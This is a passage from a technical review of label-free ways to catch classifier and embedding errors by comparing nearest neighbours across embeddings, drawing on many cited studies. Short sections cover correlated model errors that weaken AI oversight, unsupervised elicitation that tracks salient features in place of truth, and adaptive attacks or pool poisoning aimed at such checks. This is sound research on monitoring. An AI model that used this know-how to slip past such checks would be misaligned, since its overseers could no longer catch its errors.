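
Embroid improved between 72% and 91% of the runs, depending on the model. The simple majority accounts for roughly two thirds to three quarters of the gain, so a project could get most of the benefit without the weights. The sixth model, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, scored 68.5 with Embroid, slightly above the score of GPT-JT without it, although GPT-JT is several times larger.

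Embroid corrects predictions instead of flagging them. A higher F1 suggests that it repaired more answers than it spoiled, but it doesn't show what share of the changed answers had been wrong, which is the precision a reviewer would want to know. The models also started with unusually low scores. Even GPT-3.5 scored only about 81, so there were many errors to find. If a classifier is already right 95% of the time, the same rate of unnecessary changes could do more harm than good. It is somewhat reassuring that Embroid improved GPT-JT's scores on 89% of the tasks where the model already scored above 80, by 4.1 points on average.

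Embroid fails when errors are consistent. In an artificial dataset with two clusters of 500 points, Guha and colleagues gradually raised the share of wrong predictions in one cluster to 100%. Embroid's accuracy fell, eventually below that of the original predictions.

### Why compare neighbours instead of coordinates

If two embeddings represent an image differently, that may be a sign of trouble, whatever the predictions are. Subtracting one vector from the other would not measure this difference meaningfully. The vectors might have different numbers of dimensions, such as 512 and 768, and even if the numbers match, the axes are arbitrary. Suppose one embedding puts baboons at (1, 0) and vervet monkeys at (0, 1), while another puts baboons at (0, 1) and vervet monkeys at (−1, 0). The second embedding is the first rotated by 90 degrees, so every vector is different but all the distances are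 the same, and a classifier built on either could make identical predictions.

*Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models* (Park, Julistiono and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, for any amount of variation between an input's vectors, there are embeddings with at least that much variation whose best classifiers still agree perfectly on the input. Comparing neighbour lists avoids this problem because rotating an embedding doesn't change which points are nearest.

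A simple way to compare two lists is the Jaccard similarity, the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of five have three inputs in common, it is 3/7, or 0.43. Park and colleagues compute this for every pair of embeddings and add up the results, which they call neighbourhood consistency. They also explain why a shared neighbour should be reassuring. Let *r* be a reference input that lies within ε of *x* in every embedding, and suppose that each classifier's output changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. If *s* is the standard deviation of the classifiers' outputs for *r*, then

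(standard deviation of the outputs for *x*) ≤ √2 × *L* × ε + *s*

So if the classifiers agree about *r*, they must nearly agree about *x*. The bound limits only how much they differ, so they can agree and still be wrong. For example, if ten classifiers all label a vervet monkey as a baboon, their standard deviation is zero.

Park and colleagues trained embeddings without labels in sets of ten, using the same method and images within each set but different random starting values. They then trained simple classifiers on the embeddings and tested whether neighbourhood consistency could predict which images the classifiers would handle well. They measured consistency using lists of 100 neighbours from a reference pool of 5,000 images. They scored the predictions with Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three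 training methods and two network sizes, τ was between 0.17 and 0.37 for predicting the accuracy of the classifiers' probabilities. A τ of 0.33 means that about two thirds of pairs are in the right order.

That is a modest signal, but neighbourhood consistency was the best of four scores in 11 of these 12 settings. The variance of the vectors themselves had a correlation with the wrong sign in eight of them, much as the theorem would suggest. When the researchers trained the embeddings on one dataset and tested them on others, τ for neighbourhood consistency stayed positive but fell to between 0.01 and 0.16, and vector length sometimes predicted better. The four scores did not include softmax confidence, because the method is for judging an embedding before anyone has built a classifier on it.

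A variant of the method needs only one embedding. It adds random noise to the network's parameters to make nine or ten slightly altered copies, then compares their neighbour lists. The noise must be large enough to change some lists without scrambling all of them, so Park and colleagues choose the amount that spreads the scores most widely, which requires no labels. The resulting scores also had a positive τ in every setting. This variant would suit a project that has only a classifier, although copies of one network are unlikely to reveal a mistake built into that network.

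### Comparing a classifier with a foundation model

Deng, Xiong and Hooi (2023), in *Great Models Think Alike*, apply the idea to a particular classifier's errors. They compare an image's neighbours in the classifier's own embedding with its neighbours in the embedding of a foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as CLIP. They rank the whole pool by closeness to the image in the foundation model's embedding, then score each of the classifier's *k* nearest neighbours 1/log(*i* + 1), where *i* is its rank. The agreement score is the sum of these scores divided by the largest possible sum.

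With *k* = 3, the agreement score is 0.95 if the classifier's three neighbours have ranks 1, 2 and 5 in the foundation model, and 0.24 if they have ranks 50, 60 and 70. Dividing all the classifier's raw scores by *t* + *t*ₛ × (agreement score) then adjusts its confidence without changing the predicted class. A suitable *t*ₛ lowers the confidence when agreement is low.

The pool needs no labels, and Deng and colleagues used an unlabelled pool for one dataset. However, they chose *k*, *t* and *t*ₛ using at least 1,000 labelled validation images per dataset, so the full method is not strictly label-free. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-50 classifier. The first foundation model is a version of CLIP and the second is a vision transformer (another kind of image network) trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

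| Test images | Confidence | Trust score | One foundation model | Two foundation models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.975 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.884 | 0.891 | 0.896 | 0.910 |
| STL-10 | 0.957 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Birds | 0.860 | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.891 |
| Food | 0.888 | 0.857 | 0.923 | 0.922 |
| ImageNet | 0.862 | 0.754 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| Blurred CIFAR-10 | 0.778 | 0.820 | 0.890 | 0.928 |
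| Blurred CIFAR-100 | 0.777 | 0.808 | 0.806 | 0.835 |

These results are better than those usually achieved with neighbours in the classifier's own embedding, and the biggest gains are on blurred images, where confidence is weakest. ImageNet is the exception. The gains were also smaller with a stronger classifier. When the classifier was itself a vision transformer, one foundation model raised the AUROC over confidence by an average of 0.008 on the six ordinary datasets, compared with 0.024 when the classifier was ResNet-50.

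Which points are neighbours seems to matter more than their exact ranking. Replacing the score with Jaccard similarity reduced the average AUROC only from 0.927 to 0.926. Two measures that are less tolerant of distortions between embeddings gave 0.909 and 0.910, no better than plain confidence at 0.911.

Comparing neighbour lists may catch some errors that a vote cannot, because it ignores the predictions. In the worked example, the classifier labels a whole group of vervet monkeys "baboon", so no vote among predictions can expose the error on input C. But if the classifier makes this mistake because its embedding mixes the two species, and a foundation model keeps them apart, the neighbour lists will differ and the agreement score will be low. The score will also be low for correctly classified baboons in the same mixture, so a reviewer would have to find the errors within the flagged group.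 If both embeddings mix the species in the same way, or if the classifier separates them and then gives one group the wrong name, the lists may match and the error stays hidden. Deng and colleagues did not test consistent errors separately.

Near-copies also distort comparisons between embeddings. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compares 18 medical models by the average share of nearest neighbours they have in common, with *k* = 10 and 2,500 cases at a time. It draws the cases without repeats, because a duplicated case would be its own nearest neighbour in both models. Frames from the same camera-trap burst would have almost the same effect, because they would be on every embedding's neighbour list and make the embeddings appear to agree.

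### Checking the predicted class in a second embedding

With a few labelled examples, a check can test more directly whether an input looks like other members of its predicted class. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents TrustVLM, which does this for CLIP. TrustVLM takes 16 labelled images of each class and averages their vectors in an image embedding to get a prototype. Its score is CLIP's confidence plus the cosine similarity between the new image and the prototype for the predicted class.

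The prototype method uses class averages instead of individual neighbours, so it avoids hubs and the problem of rare classes. However, if the members of a class look very different, their average may resemble none of them. On ten datasets, including flowers, cars, textures and satellite images, the mean AUROC rose from 0.822 with confidence to 0.870 with prototypes in the DINOv2 embedding. At a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, the share of errors accepted fell from 70% to 54%. One labelled image per class was enough to beat confidence, and the benefit levelled off above about four images.

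Similarity to the prototype alone had an AUROC of 0.772, much worse than confidence. Adding the two scores helps, apparently because their errors differ.

Dong and colleagues also tested the method on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most training images show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. The method's lead over confidence was smaller when the prototypes came from those training images than when they came from images like the ones being tested. A camera-trap project that builds its prototypes from another site's images runs the same risk, because the prototypes are averages that include that site's vegetation.

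Anyone with labels for prototypes could also use them to improve the classifier. When Dong and colleagues let the prototypes contribute to the prediction, mean accuracy on the ten datasets rose from 64% to 76%. The AUROC of the check fell from 0.870 to 0.843 because the remaining errors were harder to tell from correct predictions. A reviewer would probably still prefer the system with prototypes contributing to the prediction, since it makes a third fewer mistakes.

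*LEMON* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2025) uses neighbours in both images and text to find wrong labels and captions in datasets. In one example, a picture of a train has a caption about a plane. Similar pictures have captions about trains, and similar captions belong to pictures of planes. LEMON's score is a weighted sum of three distances: between the image and its caption, between the caption and those of similar images, and between the image and those with similar captions. The score gives less weight to neighbours that are far away or look mislabelled.

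Combining the signals protects against relying on the wrong one. On CIFAR-10 with labels from crowd workers, image neighbours alone had an AUROC of 0.978 and CLIP's image-text similarity alone had 0.922. On a small version of ImageNet with wrong labels from the web, image neighbours had 0.832 and CLIP's similarity had 0.893. LEMON with fixed settings scored 0.977 and 0.895 on the two datasets, close to the better signal each time.

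LEMON did less well on captions. With the same fixed settings, it was slightly worse than image-text similarity alone on three of four caption datasets. After tuning on labelled examples, it was better on three of the four, and Zhang and colleagues found that 100 to 500 examples were enough for tuning. A project without labels would therefore not know whether the extra terms were helping.

Those errors were human mistakes or artificial caption swaps. Confusions between similar classes are harder to find, as they were for SimiFeat. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) compares random wrong labels with labels swapped between similar classes. A neighbour score detected the random labels with an AUROC of 0.99 and the swapped labels with an AUROC of 0.92. Its average precision (precision averaged over recall levels) fell much further, from 0.83 to 0.51, and combining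 the score with the model's own uncertainty raised it only to 0.55.

### More embeddings or a better one

Adding an embedding to a check gives it more votes, and may also give it a better embedding than any it had before. A fair comparison would vary the number of embeddings while keeping their quality the same, and vice versa.

Dong and colleagues come close to the second comparison. They kept the score fixed and changed only the embedding that holds the prototypes.

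| Embedding for the prototypes | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (confidence only) | 0.822 |
| CLIP's own image embedding | 0.847 |
| MoCo v2 | 0.844 |
| DINOv2 | 0.870 |

About half of the total gain came from comparing images in CLIP's own embedding, without a second model. DINOv2 provided the other half. MoCo v2, a separately trained network, did slightly worse than CLIP's own embedding, so the gain did not come merely from using a second model. DINOv2 was not best in every case. For car models, it scored 0.821, while CLIP's own embedding scored 0.837.

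Embedding quality matters more on medical data. Zhang and colleagues looked for chest X-rays paired with the wrong report, using three versions of CLIP. With fixed settings, LEMON reached an AUROC of 0.66 using a version trained on general biomedical images. Training CLIP from scratch on the X-ray collection, wrong reports included, raised this to 0.77, and a version trained on the clean collection reached 0.88. Within each version, adding the neighbour terms to plain image-text similarity raised AUROC by at most about 0.02 at these settings. Guha and colleagues also found that embeddings suited to the domain tended to help with text. Replacing two general embeddings with two legal ones improved results on 77% of legal tasks, and replacing them with two scientific ones improved results on 92% of scientific tasks.

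The best evidence that using more embeddings helps in itself comes from Park and colleagues. Their embeddings differed only in their random starting values, so none should have been much better than the rest. The correlation between neighbour agreement and performance rose as they went from two embeddings to ten, and two were generally enough to beat the other scores. But they measured the joint performance of classifiers built on all the embeddings, so the benefit could be smaller when checking a single deployed classifier.

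Two other results do not separate the effect of using more embeddings from the effect of using better ones. Adding a strong OpenAI embedding to Embroid raised F1 by an average of 2 points on 19 tasks. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, the first foundation model raised AUROC by an average of 0.016 over the confidence baseline across six datasets and two classifiers, and a second added only 0.003. The second model added 0.038 on blurred CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-50 classifier, but this may be because it works better on blurred images, since there are no figures for it alone on those images.

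The choice of which embedding to add also matters. Deng and colleagues compared 23 pretrained models and found that those trained on the same dataset tended to give similar agreement scores, even when their designs differed greatly. They recommend choosing models with different training data, provided that they perform about equally well. The most reliable guide for choosing a single model was how accurately its nearest neighbours predicted the true classes in the dataset at hand. This accuracy had a correlation of between 0.83 and 0.96 with success at finding errors, but measuring it requires labels. Without labels, they suggest picking the model with the highest accuracy on ImageNet, which is sensible for photographs of flowers but risky for X-rays.

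I think these results favor spending a project's limited time on finding one embedding that suits the data, then adding a second trained on different data.

### A rival without neighbours

The self-training ensembles of Chen and colleagues also look for disagreement, but they get it by training new classifiers. The method needs the original labelled training set and the unlabelled deployment inputs, and works in rounds:

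1. Train several models on the labelled training set.
2. Flag each deployment input for which the models' majority prediction differs from that of the classifier under test.
3. Give each flagged input the majority prediction as a provisional label.
4. Train the models further on the training set and the provisional labels, with less weight on the latter, and return to step 2.

Most experiments used five models and five rounds. The provisional labels don't all have to be right, because they mainly serve to keep the models disagreeing with the classifier on inputs already flagged. The method works only if the models are right where the classifier is right, and either right or in disagreement with one another where it is wrong. In one experiment on handwritten digits with altered backgrounds, the models were wrong on at most 3.4% of the inputs that the classifier got right, while two of them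 disagreed on at least 27% of the difficult inputs.

Chen and colleagues tested two versions. One starts the models from different random values. The other trains them so that the training and deployment inputs have similar distributions in the embedding, which can make the models more accurate on the deployment data. The table shows the average F1 for finding errors across five groups of datasets, which contain 59 pairs of training and test sets in total.

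| Data | Confidence | Trust score | Random starts | Matched embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Office objects | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

The ensembles are far ahead on the first three groups, moderately ahead on camera traps, and hardly ahead on reviews. Part of the gap may be due to thresholds. F1 depends on the threshold, and one that suits the training data can work badly on new data even if the score ranks the errors well. The ensembles set their threshold by majority vote, which is an advantage for a project without labels. They also estimated accuracy well. On the camera-trap data, the version with random starts was off by 1.5 percentage points on average, whereas the classifier's average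 confidence was off by 39.

The trust score is the only neighbour method in this comparison, and it uses a single embedding. Testing the ensembles directly against neighbours in several strong embeddings would be more informative, but neither Chen and colleagues nor the later papers on multiple embeddings do this. A neighbour check embeds each input once per embedding and trains nothing, while the ensemble has to train several models for every new collection, and a project that bought its classifier may not have the training set needed for this.

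The ensembles are more likely than a vote among predictions to catch a consistent error like input C, because they learn from true labels instead of the classifier's output. But they learn from the same labelled examples as the classifier. Chen and colleagues warn that a check model can make mistakes similar to the classifier's, which leaves those errors unflagged and makes the estimated accuracy too high.

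## Measurements of errors that embeddings and classifiers share

A second embedding can expose an error only if it doesn't fail on the same input as the first. The earlier independence calculation showed how much this matters. Several research groups have measured how often separate models fail on the same inputs, most directly with medical images.

### Images with the wrong neighbours

Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn (2026), in *CANDOR*, tested 22 embeddings on 605,443 images, about nine tenths of them chest X-rays. Each task was to detect one finding, such as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Images with the finding are positives and the rest are negatives. For each positive, they compute two averages:

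*c*⁺ = mean cosine similarity to its 5 nearest positives

*c*⁻ = mean cosine similarity to its 5 nearest negatives

A positive is discordant if *c*⁻ is larger than *c*⁺. In one example, an X-ray with pneumothorax had a *c*⁻ of 0.495 and a *c*⁺ of 0.290. The discordance rate, *D*, is the share of positives that are discordant. Computing *D* requires true labels but no trained classifier, so it describes only the embedding.

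The comparison is unfair if negatives outnumber positives, because a larger set is likely to contain a closer match. If an embedding is pure noise and the pool has 100 positives and 10,000 negatives, the nearest image is a negative 99% of the time. CANDOR therefore draws equal numbers of positives and negatives, all from the same hospital and the same X-ray view. If the embedding contains no information about the finding, swapping the labels of the two sets reverses the sign of *c*⁻ − *c*⁺ without changing its distribution. Both signs are therefore equally likely, so *D* is 1/2.

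The correction lowers *D* substantially. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues shuffled the labels, the median *D* was 0.498 with equal sets and 0.996 with all the images. With the true labels, the 11 embeddings tested on chest X-rays had *D* values between 0.277 and 0.463 with equal sets, all better than chance, and between 0.732 and 0.927 with all the images.

The trust score has the same weakness, even though it doesn't count votes. If a pool contains ten labelled jaguars and 10,000 other animals, a real jaguar may get a low trust score just because the other animals outnumber the jaguars.

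An embedding with a rate near 1/2 can still be useful to a classifier. For glaucoma, the median *D* was 0.500, yet simple classifiers trained on the same embeddings detected the disease with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.72. A neighbour check would have had almost no useful information there.

### How often embeddings fail together

For every pair of chest embeddings and each of 12 findings, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared the number of positives discordant in both embeddings with the number expected by chance. The overlap was above chance in 655 of 660 comparisons, and significantly above chance in 606. It was also significant in all 268 comparisons for skin, eye, tissue and breast images.

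I doubt that the results for birds and aircraft are more encouraging, even though only about half of those pairs overlapped significantly more than chance would predict. The bird dataset has about 59 images per species, and a typical embedding made about 5% of them, or three images, discordant. Two random sets of three would share an image about 15% of the time, so even a real overlap of one image is not significant. The average overlap in excess of chance was higher for birds than for any of the six other tasks outside chest radiography.

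Overlap can have harmless causes, such as label errors. If someone labelled a healthy X-ray "pneumothorax", every good embedding would place it among healthy X-rays, and it would count as a shared failure. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues list label errors as one possible explanation, along with difficult cases, related network designs and identical image preparation, but their data don't separate these explanations.

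Classifiers trained on the embeddings missed 30.1% of discordant positives and 16.5% of other positives. The researchers then combined the 11 classifiers to try to recover 263 positives that were discordant in most of the 11 chest embeddings.

| Rule | Share of the 263 missed | False alarms among negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Average single classifier | 42.6% | 52.7% |
| Majority vote | 41.8% | 54.4% |
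| Mean probability | 49.4% | 44.4% |
| Trained combination | 43.3% | 41.8% |
| Positive if any classifier is positive | 4.9% | 88.0% |

Voting hardly helped. If the classifiers had missed images independently, all 11 would have missed at most 0.426¹¹ of the 263 images, or about 0.01%. Instead, all 11 missed the same 13 images, or 4.9%. The last rule finds nearly all the positives, but only because it also falsely flags almost nine in ten negatives.

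Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also tried to find classifiers' errors without using the label of the image being checked. Their first score is high when the labels of the nearest training images are mixed. On chest X-rays its AUROC was 0.522, barely above chance, compared with 0.868 for confidence. The score ignores the classifier's prediction, and it is zero for a positive image whose nearest neighbours are all negative, so this result is a poor test of neighbour agreement.

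The second score is much closer to a neighbour check. It compares *c*⁺ and *c*⁻ using the classifier's prediction in place of the true label, so a prediction looks suspicious if the image is nearer to the other class. It reached 0.652, compared with 0.791 for confidence. Both scores used one embedding at a time, so the result doesn't rule out a gain from combining embeddings or from adding neighbour information to confidence.

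### Pairs that one embedding merges and another separates

Embeddings don't always fail together. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) collected pairs of images that CLIP embeds as nearly the same (cosine similarity above 0.95) but DINOv2 embeds as clearly different (below 0.6). People and AI systems from 2023 then answered a simple question about each image in 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, while most of the AI systems got both questions in a pair right less often than the 25% expected from guessing.

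These pairs show that a second embedding can preserve a difference that the first one loses, but not how often this happens, because the search kept only pairs on which the embeddings disagreed. The difference may also be irrelevant to the class. For example, distinguishing a baboon facing left from one facing right doesn't help a check detect errors, because both are baboons.

The study sorted the differences into nine kinds, including direction, number and viewpoint, and tested ten versions of CLIP on them. The versions came from several developers and ranged from about 430 million to 5 billion parameters. More data and larger networks helped with only two of the nine kinds. If a project used three versions of CLIP as its embeddings, the three would therefore probably share the same blind spots. The weaknesses also carried over to systems built on CLIP. For two of them, performance across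 the nine kinds correlated with CLIP's at above 0.7.

*un²CLIP* (2025) reports that further training reduced such blind spots in several CLIP models, making them better at telling these pairs apart. This improves the embedding but could also make CLIP more like DINOv2, and so less independent as a second check.

### Are embeddings becoming more alike?

According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, neural networks' embeddings converge on a shared model of the world as the networks become more capable, even when they are trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. If the hypothesis is right, independent embeddings will become harder to find.

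Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that part of the evidence was an artefact. Some measures of similarity rise when embeddings have more dimensions, even if the embeddings are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours deep networks. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which inputs correspond, repeating the whole comparison many times, and finding the score *t* that shuffled data rarely exceed. The calibrated score is

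(*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

where *s* is the original score and 1 is the maximum. Anything below *t* counts as zero.

They applied this to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, using 1,024 images with captions. After calibration, the correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between the share of ten nearest neighbours in common and the language model's ability stayed near 0.85. Chance overlap is only about 1% here (10/1,023), so there was little to correct. As the language models became more able, the paired models agreed more on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

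You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. They connected all the inputs in each embedding by the shortest network of links, then counted the links that two embeddings had in common. This overlap also tended to grow with the models' capacity. Requiring the links to have similar lengths weakened it considerably, which is another reason to compare lists of neighbours instead of distances.

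Agreement between models tends to fall as the pool grows. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), the overlap between image and text models fell by up to a factor of 50, which suggests that the overlap came mostly from broad categories. The nearest match to a baboon may be any monkey in a small pool, but it depends on finer details in a large one. The overlap between two image models, which a camera-trap project would normally be comparing, fell by no more than a factor of two.

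Two embeddings can share neighbours without sharing errors. If both place a vervet monkey among other vervet monkeys, they agree because they are both right. Researchers have to look at the models' answers to find out whether they make errors on the same inputs.

### Models that give the same wrong answer

The largest studies of this kind use language models and multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions and 349 models on 12,032. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in the first set, compared with 33% for random choices. In the second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

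This makes extra classes less helpful to a check. Suppose a second model is also wrong on 30% of the classifier's errors. It misses 10% of the errors if its wrong answers match the classifier's a third of the time, and 18% if they match 60% of the time.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after they controlled for company and architecture. When they graded models against another model's answers instead of the true ones, they overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader.

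Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, independently, are both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

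If the two models are in fact both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models give to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

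Later results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but with four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that the group collectively knows the answer.

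*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the forecasting errors of three models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because if an event with a 10% chance happens, every forecaster who gave it 10% is wrong by the same amount. The correct label for a photograph doesn't depend on chance in this way, so the 0.77 figure doesn't carry over to classifiers.

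### Choosing a second model

Correlated errors reduce the value of a second model without removing it. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one language model answer a question and a second one read the answer. Their main score is the second model's perplexity, a measure of surprise. For an answer of *T* tokens (words or parts of words), it is

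exp(−(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(token))

where *p* is the probability that the second model gives each token after reading everything before it. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25. With a probability of 0.02, it has a perplexity of 50.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73 for finding wrong answers, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Checking whether the second model gave the same answer worked about as well on MMLU and much better on school mathematics problems (0.90 against 0.62). However, this check requires the second model to write its own answer.

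On MMLU, the accuracy gap between the first and second models had almost no correlation with the AUROC (0.12). The highest scores came from pairs of similar size but different families, and Gorbett and Jana conclude that architectural diversity matters more than superior ability.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of architecture, because models from different families also differ in their training data and developers. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that even Mamba, a markedly different architecture, may not be enough to make errors more diverse. Models of similar size can also differ in ability. In one of the best pairs, with an AUROC of 0.90, the first model answered 56% of questions correctly and the second 72%.

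On TriviaQA, which asks open-ended factual questions, a larger gap in accuracy did help (a correlation of 0.63). For one pair whose accuracies differed by a single percentage point, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to the second model lacking the same knowledge, so that it didn't rate the first model's mistakes as unlikely. All seven models in the study had at most 8 billion parameters. Since errors become more similar as models improve, the advantage of using a second model from a different family might be smaller among stronger models.

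These findings support the earlier advice to pick a second embedding trained on different data, as long as it is good enough for the task. They don't show how different it has to be.

### When the labels teach the mistake

Models can also share an error because they learned it from the same labels. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited a collection of 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies, each labelled with one of 16 categories. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every label against written criteria. About 10.5% of all labels were wrong, and 31% of those in the "letter" category were.

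The errors were systematic. Of the 3,878 documents relabelled from "letter", 84% were memos, and of the 2,129 relabelled from "invoice", 87% were budgets. Confident learning, a standard way to find wrong labels, trains a model on the labels and flags those to which the model assigns low probability. It failed here because the model learned the systematic errors and assigned high probability to the wrong labels.

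A neighbour vote might do better on some of these errors. The collection has about 23,500 correctly labelled memos and 3,253 known memos labelled "letter". If the two groups were evenly mixed, only about 12% of a memo's neighbours would have the label "letter", and the vote would expose the mistake. The vote would fail if the mislabelled memos shared a distinct layout and formed a separate group. Larson and Leach didn't test this.

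Larson and Leach describe one group of pages on which no neighbour check could work. The collection includes nearly 500 placeholder pages with the words "image not available". None of them belongs in any of the 16 categories, but most are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set, even the 11 with some other label. The pages look so alike that almost any embedding would put them together, and every neighbour would confirm the wrong prediction.

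Near-copies are common in the rest of the collection too. About 35% of test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, sometimes the same form filled in differently. Most pages also carry an identification code from the lawsuits. A classifier given only features of these codes was right 69% of the time, so documents can have similar embeddings and get the same prediction for reasons unrelated to their type.

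### Finding the most prominent feature instead of the truth

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a related problem in language models. Unsupervised elicitation tries to get a model to label statements as true or false without human labels. One method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the model's internal activations along which a statement and its denial get confident, opposite scores. Like a neighbour check, it relies on consistency, but other properties of a statement can be just as consistent as its truth.

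In one experiment, the model had to choose the better of two solutions to a maths problem. The researchers added a sentence reporting a professor's answer, which matched one of the solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion was a more prominent feature to the model than punctuation or tense.

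They also used politicians' statements, each labelled for accuracy and political leaning. With a prompt about whether a statement was correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. On a set of online comments, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as sexual content, even with a prompt about sexual content.

In camera-trap data, the prominent feature might be the background. If both the embedding and the classifier relied on it, neighbours' predicted labels would agree whatever animals the images showed.

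Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 directions, hoping that one of them might correspond to truth. They weighted each direction either by its agreement with the others or by its success on an easier task with labels. Some of these ensembles were the only methods to follow accuracy more than political leaning on the politicians' statements. On the online comments, the only method to succeed was one that repeatedly prompts the model with its own earlier labels. No method did well on every test, and a user without labels couldn't have known which to choose. The researchers also made the tests easier for the fully unsupervised methods based on activations by using the true labels to decide which end of the direction meant "true". The flipped cluster in the theory section shows why unlabelled data can't settle that.

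In one experiment, the methods had to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones, and they did worse when errors were rare. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, the only method with an AUROC above 0.75 had learned from labels on an easier task. Its AUROC was 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

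## Experiments with adversarial examples

An attacker usually alters an input to mislead one particular classifier, while a blurred photograph can mislead every embedding at once. Some adversarial examples should therefore be easier to catch than errors on natural inputs that all the embeddings share.

Suppose somebody alters a photograph of a vervet monkey so that the classifier labels it "baboon". If the alteration barely moves the photograph in a second embedding, its neighbours there are still mostly other vervet monkeys. Those photographs are unaltered, so the classifier still labels most of them correctly. If it labels all five nearest neighbours "vervet monkey", the agreement is 0/5 and the check flags the photograph. None of the detectors below runs exactly this check, but several test parts of it.

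### Why the neighbours may not change

A simplified example shows why an adversarial change to an image might barely affect a second embedding. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image, with every weight either +1 or −1. Changing each value by one step in the direction that raises the score raises it by 150,528 in total. In a second model with unrelated weights, about half of those steps raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel and the score typically changes by only √150,528, or about 388.

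Real models are trained on similar images, so their weights are related, and an alteration designed for one model often transfers to others. An attacker who knows about the check can try an adaptive attack, which aims to fool both the check and the classifier. An attacker who can add inputs to an unlabelled pool may be able to influence the neighbours' votes without altering the classifier.

Checking neighbours in the classifier's own embedding detects fewer of these errors than checking them in a separate embedding. An image that the classifier mislabels "baboon" usually lies close to real baboons in the classifier's last layer, so its nearest neighbours there tend to have the same label.

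Shalev, Adi and Keshet (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations*, tested whether varied training makes models respond differently to the same attack. They built a network with five output branches. Each branch learned to predict the class name's vector in a different word embedding (a system that gives words with similar meanings similar vectors). For comparison, they trained five ordinary classifiers from different random starting values. With both the branches and the classifiers, they flagged an image unless all five predictions agreed.

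The images came from 645 ImageNet classes, and the attack targeted a separate network. The five branches flagged 62% of attacked images and 15% of clean ones, while the five ordinary classifiers flagged 44% and 12%. When both groups flagged 3% of clean images, the branches caught 29% of attacked images and the ordinary classifiers caught 15%. At that rate, if 100 of 10,000 images were attacked, only 9% of the images flagged by the branches would be attacked ones. Shalev and colleagues suggest that different training targets reduce the transfer of attacks. Their check compares predictions instead of neighbours, and they did not test adaptive attacks.

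### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

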